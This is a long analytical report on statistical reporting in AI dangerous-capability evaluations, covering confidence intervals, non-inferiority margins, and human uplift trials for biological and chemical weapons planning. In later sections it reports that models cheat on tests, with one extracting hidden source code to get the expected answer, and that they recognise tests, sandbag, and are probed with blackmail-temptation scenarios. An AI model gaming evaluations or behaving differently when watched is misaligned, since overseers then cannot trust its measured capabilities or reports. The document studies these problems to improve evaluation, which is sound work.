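Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if its true score on a benchmark is 50% or higher, and the model scores 40%. If the benchmark has 40 items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 26% to 55%, so the result doesn't rule out that the model is dangerous. With 400 items, the interval for the same score runs from 35% to 45%, so the developer can reasonably say the model is below the threshold on questions of this kind.

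A small test can miss a model that is above the threshold. A model with a true score of 55% would score below the 50% threshold in about one in five tests with 40 items, but in about one in 50 tests with 400 items.

The developer can calculate in advance which scores would be low enough. For the whole interval to lie below 50%, the model may answer at most 13 of 40 items correctly (33%), or at most 180 of 400 (45%). Reporting such scores would address the reporting standard in which McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. A 50% threshold alone is not enough, because the score that rules the capability out also depends on the size of the test.

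Requiring the whole interval to fall below the threshold would make short tests hard to pass. A model with a true score of 40% is below the threshold, but on a 40-item test it would pass only if it scored 13 or fewer, which would happen about 21% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer would have to treat a safe model as possibly dangerous. With 400 items, the same model would pass about 98% of the time. The rule would therefore give developers a reason to write longer tests, which a requirement to report the score alone does not.

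### No more dangerous than the last model

Developers also argue that a new model adds little risk because it scores about the same as an older one. In the earlier example of two models at 60% and 62% on 200 items, the paired 95% interval for the increase ran from −4.8 to +8.8 points, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference". But if the new model's true score were five points higher than the older model's, a test of this size would fail to detect the increase about 70% of the time. A developer could make a finding of "no significant difference" even more likely by using fewer items.

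Drug regulators avoid this problem with non-inferiority trials. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), such a trial aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a small amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The company chooses the margin before the trial. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the drugs, and the whole interval must lie on the acceptable side of the margin. This reverses the burden of proof, so a small trial with a wide interval counts against the company.

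The European Medicines Agency's proposed replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), also covers safety comparisons, which are meant to show that a new treatment doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect. AI developers make a similar claim about new models.

A higher score on a dangerous capability is worse, so in an AI test the upper end of the interval would have to be below the margin. Suppose the margin is three points, and the new model scores two points higher than the old one on each of three benchmarks of different sizes.

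| Items | 95% interval for the increase | Statistically significant increase? | Increase shown to be under three points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.8 to +8.8 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −0.1 to +4.1 | No | No |
| 20,000 | +1.3 to +2.7 | Yes | Yes |

The 20,000-item test clearly shows that the new model is a little more capable, but it also shows that the increase is within the margin. The method is meant to allow this. Under the 2005 guideline, a drug that is slightly but measurably worse can pass, and if that is unacceptable, the margin is too wide. If the two models were equally capable, the developer would need about 2,100 items for an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin.

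Several of the agency's rules would carry over to AI:

- The observed difference is not enough. If two drugs are equally good, the new one has a 50% chance of coming out ahead, however large the trial.
- A small study does not justify a wider margin, because its size has no bearing on how much worsening matters to patients.
- If no feasible trial could exclude a meaningful difference, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin that it can meet.

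The last of these would be uncomfortable for many biology benchmarks, which have too few questions to exclude a small increase.

The 2025 draft also warns about trials that cannot detect real differences between treatments, a weakness it calls a lack of assay sensitivity. Such a trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false success in a non-inferiority trial, but not in a trial designed to show that a drug is better. An AI benchmark has the same weakness when it is so easy that the two models being compared get nearly every item right. Their scores will then be almost identical, with a narrow confidence interval for the difference, even if one model is much more capable.

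Drug companies can check whether a trial is sensitive enough to detect a difference between drugs by adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial probably wasn't sensitive enough. AI developers could do the same cheaply by running the same benchmark on a third model that they know to be weaker or stronger and checking that its score differs as expected.

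### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already includes a comparison of this kind. Signatories normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons. They may skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

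A model has to meet three conditions to qualify. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. Its scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Nothing else known about the model, such as its design or safeguards, can suggest a material increase in risk.

The score condition has at least two readings. A developer might take it to mean that any increase is acceptable as long as it isn't statistically significant. On that reading, the model that scored 62% on 200 items would qualify, and a shorter benchmark would make qualifying easier. The stricter reading requires the developer to show that any increase is negligible, as in a non-inferiority trial. The same model would fail under a three-point margin, because the increase could be as large as 8.8 points.

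The stricter reading fits the text better. The Code calls for a negligible margin of error, and 8.8 points is not negligible. It also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error and missing information, so uncertainty counts against the exemption. But the Code gives no number for either margin, and it lets signatories disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Two signatories with identical results could therefore reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

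The condition needs some tolerance because it applies to every relevant benchmark. If a new model and its equally capable predecessor took ten independent tests, the new model would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all ten. A rule based on raw scores would therefore reject almost every model that was exactly as safe as its predecessor.

Repeated comparisons could also let risk rise gradually. If each of five successive models scored up to three points higher than the one before, the last could be 15 points above the original reference model. The Code limits this by requiring a reference model to either predate the Code or have completed the full risk assessment, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment apparently can't become the reference for the next one.

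### When a bare result is enough

A verified success disproves the claim that a model can't do something. One completed network attack was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry one out, and a confidence interval would have added nothing to that finding.

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), developers usually test models on proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. If a model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying its release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model is safe. That inference holds only if the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real activity, and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. A larger sample doesn't make these assumptions more plausible. Barnett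 and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and justify them.

The success has to be verified because a model may appear to succeed when it has found the answer online, exploited a bug in the test or fooled the grader. The task also has to be one that a model can't complete by luck. Getting one four-option multiple-choice question right doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because a guess will be right a quarter of the time.

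The success rate still affects how useful a model is to an attacker. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, even a low rate may be enough. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. If the first failure would alert the victim, the rate matters much more, and the reader again needs to know how many attempts were tested.

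Scores far above a threshold are nearly as easy to read. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, where human experts averaged 22.1%. Even if the test had only ten questions and the model had answered six correctly, the 95% interval would run from 31% to 83%, entirely above the experts' average. The same applies to scores far below a threshold. With only about 11 questions, the interval around a score of 20% would fall entirely below a 50% threshold. The exact size of the test matters mainly when the score is close to the threshold, but without any indication of the size, readers can't tell what counts as close.

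Developers can also avoid the question by assuming that a model is dangerous and adding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The precision of the capability score then matters less, because the developer relies on the safeguards, not the score, to claim that the model is safe. But tests of safeguards need sample sizes too. When OpenAI's revised variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's screening benchmark, the strength of that result depended on the number of requests. If there had been 50, the true rate of harmful answers to such requests could still have been as high as 5.8%.

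### Best scores and average scores

Averages can hide the results that matter most. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, but they suggest that the maximum may matter more for dangerous capabilities. One usable set of instructions for a chemical weapon could do great harm even if the model's other answers were worthless. The best score may also be an early sign of what the model could do with better tools. Apollo Research similarly argues that safety tests often aim to find the upper limit of a model's ability, so average performance may be irrelevant.

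Maximum scores are even harder to interpret than averages without the number of runs. If the developer runs the model more times, the average stabilizes, but the maximum keeps rising. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 5 runs will be about 62 on average, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. A new model whose best score was 75 might look much more dangerous than an old one whose best was 62, even if the only difference was that the developer ran it more times.

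An interval around the average doesn't solve this, since it doesn't describe the best run. The most useful additions are the number of runs and a chart of all the scores, which McCaslin and colleagues encourage but don't require. When comparing models, the developer should also take each model's maximum over the same number of runs.

Whether a model's best result or its average is more relevant depends partly on whether an attacker can recognize a good answer. Someone who asks for a program that breaks into a computer can try a hundred versions and keep the one that works, so the best result is a fair measure of the threat. Someone with little training who asks for a hundred laboratory protocols may be unable to pick out the correct one, so the average is closer to what they would get from the model.

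### The cost of each mistake

The usual 95% confidence level is a convention that ignores how much harm a mistake could do. A false alarm leads a developer to delay a model or add safeguards it doesn't need, and the model refuses some legitimate biologists' questions. False reassurance could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Medical editors already accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer harms when they let authors test for side effects without correcting for the number of tests.

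A simple calculation shows how the costs could set the standard of proof. If false reassurance costs C₁ and a false alarm costs C₂, a developer that wants to minimize the expected cost should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If false reassurance is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of a catastrophic capability is 1%. Calculating that probability from a confidence interval requires a prior. Still, the formula suggests that a developer should want more than 95% confidence before ruling out such a capability.

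A higher confidence level is easy to apply, and a large test can often meet it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for the upper bound at any confidence level when there are zero events. At 99%, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of 4.6, so 1,000 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.46%, instead of 0.3% at 95%. In the threshold example, the 99% interval for 40% on 400 items is 34% to 46%, which still excludes 50%.

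Upper bounds can mislead when people treat them as estimates. Drug regulators recommend the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects found only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire when the bound is used in a later decision. Suppose a developer has an old safeguard that failed in 4% of 10,000 tests and a new one that had no failures in 50. The upper bounds are about 4.3% and 5.8%, so a developer that compared only the bounds would keep the old safeguard. But if every failure rate for the new safeguard was equally likely before testing, there is about an 88% chance that its failure rate is below 4%.

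Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects what people actually know, rather than a conservative one. Two common priors meant to express no knowledge give different expected failure rates after 50 tests without a failure, 1.9% and 1.0%.

Different decisions require different summaries of the same data. A developer choosing between two safeguards should weigh all the plausible failure rates, while one claiming to have ruled out a catastrophe should look at the unfavorable end of the confidence interval. If the report states that the model failed in 0 of 50 tests, readers can calculate either summary, and can use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one if they think the stakes are high enough.

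## Do medical trial rules fit experiments on whether AI helps people do harm?

Most medical trial rules fit these experiments. A human uplift study has the same structure as a clinical trial, with access to an AI model in place of the drug, and one research team says its trial meets the full CONSORT standard. Some rules need adapting, mainly because developers replace their models within months and a safe experiment can only measure a stand-in for harm. A more basic weakness of the trials in model reports is that most have had about ten people or fewer per group.

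### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices with a little science training. They randomly assign some to work with ordinary resources, usually the internet, and give the others an AI model as well. Everyone gets the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

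People differ in skill, motivation and experience with chatbots, and random assignment tends to spread these differences evenly between those who use the model and those who don't. Benchmarks and red-teaming usually have no comparison group working without the model, so they can't show what similar people would have managed without it.

In a good drug trial, neither the participants nor the people grading the results know who got the treatment, which is hard to copy when testing a chatbot. There is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants know which group they are in and may try harder or give up sooner. Graders may also be able to guess the group from the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that answers written with a model were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, which a grader could learn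 to recognize. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by judging laboratory samples. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to staff who didn't know whose they were.

### The first trials

RAND, a US research organization, ran an early randomized trial of this kind. It had 15 teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The models dated from summer 2023. The sample size was 15, regardless of how many people were in each team. If about half the teams had a model, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard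 deviations or more, roughly the gap between an average student and one who just makes the top 7%.

OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale than those without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the smallest difference a comparison can reliably detect is about 0.8 standard deviations, and correcting for multiple tests raises that minimum. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's correction was too strict and may have hidden a real effect.

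### "2.53 times" with nine people per group

In Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, the average score rose from 25% to 63% with Claude Opus 4. The ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 that the company considered acceptable. How confident readers can be that the true ratio is below 2.8 depends on the number of participants, which was 8 to 10 per group.

The uncertainty of a ratio of two averages is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

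√[ (SE₁/average₁)² + (SE₂/average₂)² ]

Suppose that the undefined "± 13%" beside each average is the spread of individual scores. The intervals are then roughly as follows.

| Participants per group | 95% interval for the ratio | Ratio of 2.8 excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (about the real number) | 1.7 to 3.8 | No |
| 40 (invented) | 2.1 to 3.0 | No |
| 400 (invented) | 2.4 to 2.7 | Yes |

If the 13% is a standard error instead, the interval for the real trial runs from below 1 to above 8. A value below 1 would mean that the model made people worse at the task.

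Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a larger share of its 25% average than of the 63% average in the group that used the model. If the control group had averaged 20%, the ratio would have been 3.15, even with the same scores in the other group.

If no plan can score above 100%, a control average of 25% also limits the ratio to 4, so the trial could not have reached the ratio of 5 that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Nor could it have met Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, if that means a difference of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible difference was 75. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published both averages along with the ratio.

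The trial was more informative about the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Its users averaged 42% (± 11%), a ratio of 1.70. If the margins are again the spread of individual scores, the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.6, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold. Every plan in every group contained at least one critical failure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

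In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work, which is harder than planning it. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

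The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 participants with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without the models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of people to succeed with the models and 18.8% without them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had much less power than planned. The expected ratio, 2.1, is still inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success.

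The result is much clearer in absolute terms. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, far below the expected rise of 21.6 points, so the models did not enable a large share of novices to finish. It is unknown whether they doubled a small chance of finishing, which could matter if many people tried.

Participants with the AI models did seem to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the AI models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and said so.

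### An odds ratio of 4.16

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study done entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks and reported that those with AI models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly 3.5 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when few answers are right, but the two differ more as accuracy rises. If accuracy had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

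The 57 participants also did different amounts of work. Ten answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets, and alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so a confidence interval for such a study has to account for the small number of people, just as a benchmark with grouped items needs a clustered standard error.

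### Amazon's 527 planners

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Amazon before the company released one of its models. They had 527 people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. For each type of weapon, one group worked without the model and another used it from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model.

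The researchers set their criteria in advance. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans that people wrote with the model and in plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological results met these criteria. Amazon added safeguards, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers repeated the tests.

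With 35 to 49 people in each group, the comparison of new plans could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation, or somewhat larger ones after the correction. This made it much more sensitive than the earlier trials. But under the rule, a result that isn't statistically significant counts as no material uplift, so a smaller trial would have been more likely to clear the model. A non-inferiority rule would instead require the whole confidence interval to lie below 10% of the scale.

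### Trials in the 2026 model reports

Anthropic's recent trials have remained small. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Out of 18 possible critical failures, the protocols averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial had averaged 5.6, so the newer Opus model appeared worse. Anthropic cautioned that different time limits may explain some of the differences. Chance may also explain some, because the groups were so small.

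None of the twelve biologists with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. By the calculation behind the rule of three, up to 22% of such biologists might still be able to. They averaged 4.3 failures, well above Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability of fewer than 1.8, but an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

In a second trial that tested this more directly, Anthropic gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview. It would have considered even one credible plan for a catastrophic attack notable, if the model had substantially helped and the results stood out from those of earlier models. Nobody produced such a plan. But even if 10% of similar biologists could produce one, there would be a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten would. Under this kind of criterion, a developer that recruits fewer people is less likely to find a problem.

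In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described a trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reported "significant uplift" over the control group but gave no figures in that passage. If "significant" means statistically significant, then under a standard test that ranks the ten results, almost every chemist with the model must have beaten all three without it. Readers still need the size of the uplift if the word just means "large".

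The same report covered an earlier, six-team round of the crop-disease exercise. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. If all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places 20% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better.

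In its September report on that model, Anthropic said it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, but noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and urged Anthropic to recruit more.

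### CONSORT items that transfer directly

Hong and colleagues say their trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, and their paper shows what the main items look like in an uplift study.

| CONSORT asks for | What Hong and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| The sample size and the assumptions behind it | About 75 people per group, for 90% power if the models raised completion from 18.8% to 40.4% |
| Outcomes chosen in advance | A public registration before participants started |
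| Changes to the plan, with reasons | A different significance test, because so few people had succeeded |
| How chance decided the groups, and who knew the result | An independent statistician's auditable program; the analysts and all but two of the study staff did not know |
| Participant flow | 153 people assigned, 128 who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions, and all 153 in the main analysis |
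| Absolute and relative effects, with precision | Rates for each group, and a ratio with its 95% interval |

Participant flow affected whether one of their results was statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the models succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). A researcher who could choose the group after seeing the results could report either finding. Hong and colleagues had decided beforehand to include everyone in the main analysis.

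A flow diagram also helps readers check the numbers. Gupta and colleagues report a total of 527 participants, but the group sizes in their results table add up to 531. The difference is too small to affect the findings, but a diagram would show how it arose.

Researchers running a new kind of experiment are likely to change their plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after the study had ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original standard. They did this before anyone analyzing the data knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't pick a standard that favored either group.

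CONSORT's item on harms covers side effects among patients in a drug trial, but it needs to cover more in an uplift study. Such a study can injure someone in the laboratory, leave participants with dangerous skills, or spread those skills through publication. Hong and colleagues limited these risks by using harmless materials and unconnected tasks, and had an advisory board review the paper before publication. A report could state such precautions and any incidents without describing the dangerous steps.

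### What has to change

A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but the AI models that participants use may change. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of the laboratory trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This was realistic, but it meant the trial measured the effect of a changing mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues also added a new model halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. A rule should require reports to state the exact model versions, when each was available and how much participants used it.

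*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials. It finds that CONSORT and its extension for medical AI assume a medical setting and a treatment that doesn't change. So do SPIRIT and SPIRIT-AI, the matching guidelines for what researchers should write down before a trial begins. The medical guidelines also don't adequately cover control participants who secretly use AI, or how people instructed the model and used its answers.

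The reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues is mainly for benchmarks, but its appendix has preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Under that guidance, developers should report what the sample had the statistical power to detect, whether control participants might have used AI, and what incentives participants had.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the groups become more alike and the model looks safer. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, but four of the 76 participants still admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. A control group without AI is also becoming less realistic as search engines add AI answers. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a developer that used today's internet as its baseline might report a smaller uplift for the same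 model.

Incentives affect how hard people try. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most people who answered the written questions in Zhang and colleagues' study were hourly staff with no reward for good results, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have. Skill with AI also matters. In the same study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so better-trained users might have gained more.

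The outcome is the hardest thing to adapt, because an uplift study cannot ethically count attacks the way a drug trial counts deaths. In two of the studies, which tested novices with similar models from 2025, accuracy on computer tasks more than tripled, but completion of the core laboratory tasks did not detectably rise. Neither result directly measures how much a model would help a real attacker. CONSORT requires authors to define their outcome, but an uplift study should also explain why success at the task would make real harm more likely and which obstacles the study leaves out. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Some of this explanation may be too hazardous to publish, in which case an independent expert would have to check it.

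### How strict the statistics should be

Researchers disagree about how far to copy medicine's statistical tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends effect sizes with confidence intervals and sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real effects. If Hong and colleagues had used it with a two-sided test, their planned power would have fallen from 90% to less than 60%. This makes the threshold a poor fit for safety tests, where missing a real effect is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

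*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot study, instead recommends "description over power". It argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies because nobody currently uses the results for a simple yes-or-no decision. A detailed account of how people used a model can reveal more than a p-value. For example, Hong and colleagues learned from chat logs that the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences. But Anthropic had already used a trial with 8 to 10 people per group to help decide which safeguards Opus 4 needed. When a developer uses a trial to make that kind of decision, readers need a confidence interval as well as a description.

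## What uncertainty does a confidence interval leave out?

A confidence interval shows how much a result might have changed with a different sample of questions, participants or runs. It leaves out systematic error, which shifts every measurement in the same direction and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Opponents of a mandate can argue that the largest errors in AI safety tests are systematic, and that a narrow interval makes a wrong number look precise.

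A larger sample can make a confidence interval more misleading, because the interval narrows around a score that may be biased. Suppose a model could score 50% on some type of question, but poor prompting lowers its expected score to 40%. The 95% Wilson interval would include 50% about 85% of the time on a test with 25 questions, about 46% of the time with 100 questions, and almost never with 1,000.

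### Two models at 59%

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a single-answer multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. From these scores alone, a reader would probably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when SecureBio tested them this way.

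A confidence interval on the first result would not have exposed the problem. If OpenAI used about as many questions as the published version has (322), the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two scores alone, would have run from about −8 to +8 points. Readers could have taken that as evidence against a nine-point improvement. Ten times as many questions would have narrowed the interval to about ±2.4 points and made the misleading result look even more certain.

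The interval would have been accurate about the easier format, since the two models may be equally good at picking a single answer. Reed and colleagues suggest that this format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. Readers had little reason to suspect this, because a score of 59% doesn't look like a ceiling.

In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. OpenAI mentioned the single-answer format in the report, but not how it might affect the result. It did clearly explain the effect of a format change for another test in the report, where it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

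### Too little computing power

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. One common cause is a limit on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores in cybersecurity and mathematics kept rising well beyond the usual limits, and newer models generally scored higher with large limits.

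The token limit set for a test can greatly affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

AISI had earlier published such estimates at the 2.5-million-token limit and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times. This was careful work by the field's standards, but every resample came from tests with the same token limit, so the intervals couldn't show that a higher limit might multiply the result by seven.

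The error is also largest on the longest tasks, where it matters most. Tasks that take people longer tend to require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and its actual ability could be above the upper end of the confidence interval.

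On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving with more tokens before reaching the usual limit. Some of McFadyen and colleagues' results also come from tests in which the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Someone breaking into a computer gets that kind of feedback, but it may take weeks to arrive when following a laboratory protocol.

### Cheating and refusals

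Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
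|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. If METR had published only the first row, it would have satisfied a rule requiring confidence intervals, but readers would have missed most of the uncertainty.

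AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in cyber evaluations. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the published results. Asking the models is not a reliable substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Safeguards create a similar scoring problem. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in a set of tests by Artificial Analysis, which included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included such answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both took little extra work and let readers see how much the scoring method changed the results.

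### Models that recognize a test

Models other than Mythos 5.2 may also change their behavior when they recognize a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In experiments, some models have also performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

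Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehavior in about 1% of tests. With 10,000 tests, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%, far below the true rate.

The real effect may be much smaller. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". But counting such remarks isn't enough to measure the problem, because Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, according to Anthropic's report on that model.

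At least one developer has withheld results because it considered them too misleading to publish. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. The tests were many variants of three basic scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind. Withholding the results avoided false precision, but it also prevented readers from judging them for themselves.

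### Questions seen in training

Models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a model has seen 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test and answers all of those correctly, but only half of the rest. It scores 60%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 63%, although it would score about 50% on new questions.

Training on a benchmark's questions exaggerates a model's ability on a test of weapons knowledge, which may cause a false alarm. The error is more dangerous on a test of refusals, because a model that has trained on the benchmark's harmful requests will look safer than it is when users write their own requests.

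Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data overlaps with its tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of developers' transparency, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed this overlap. That doesn't show that the overlap is large. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping test questions private, but readers then have more trouble judging what the test measures.

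### Errors by automated graders

Developers often use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this can create a difference between two systems that are equally safe. They focus on the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the system to comply. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

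detection rate × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α)

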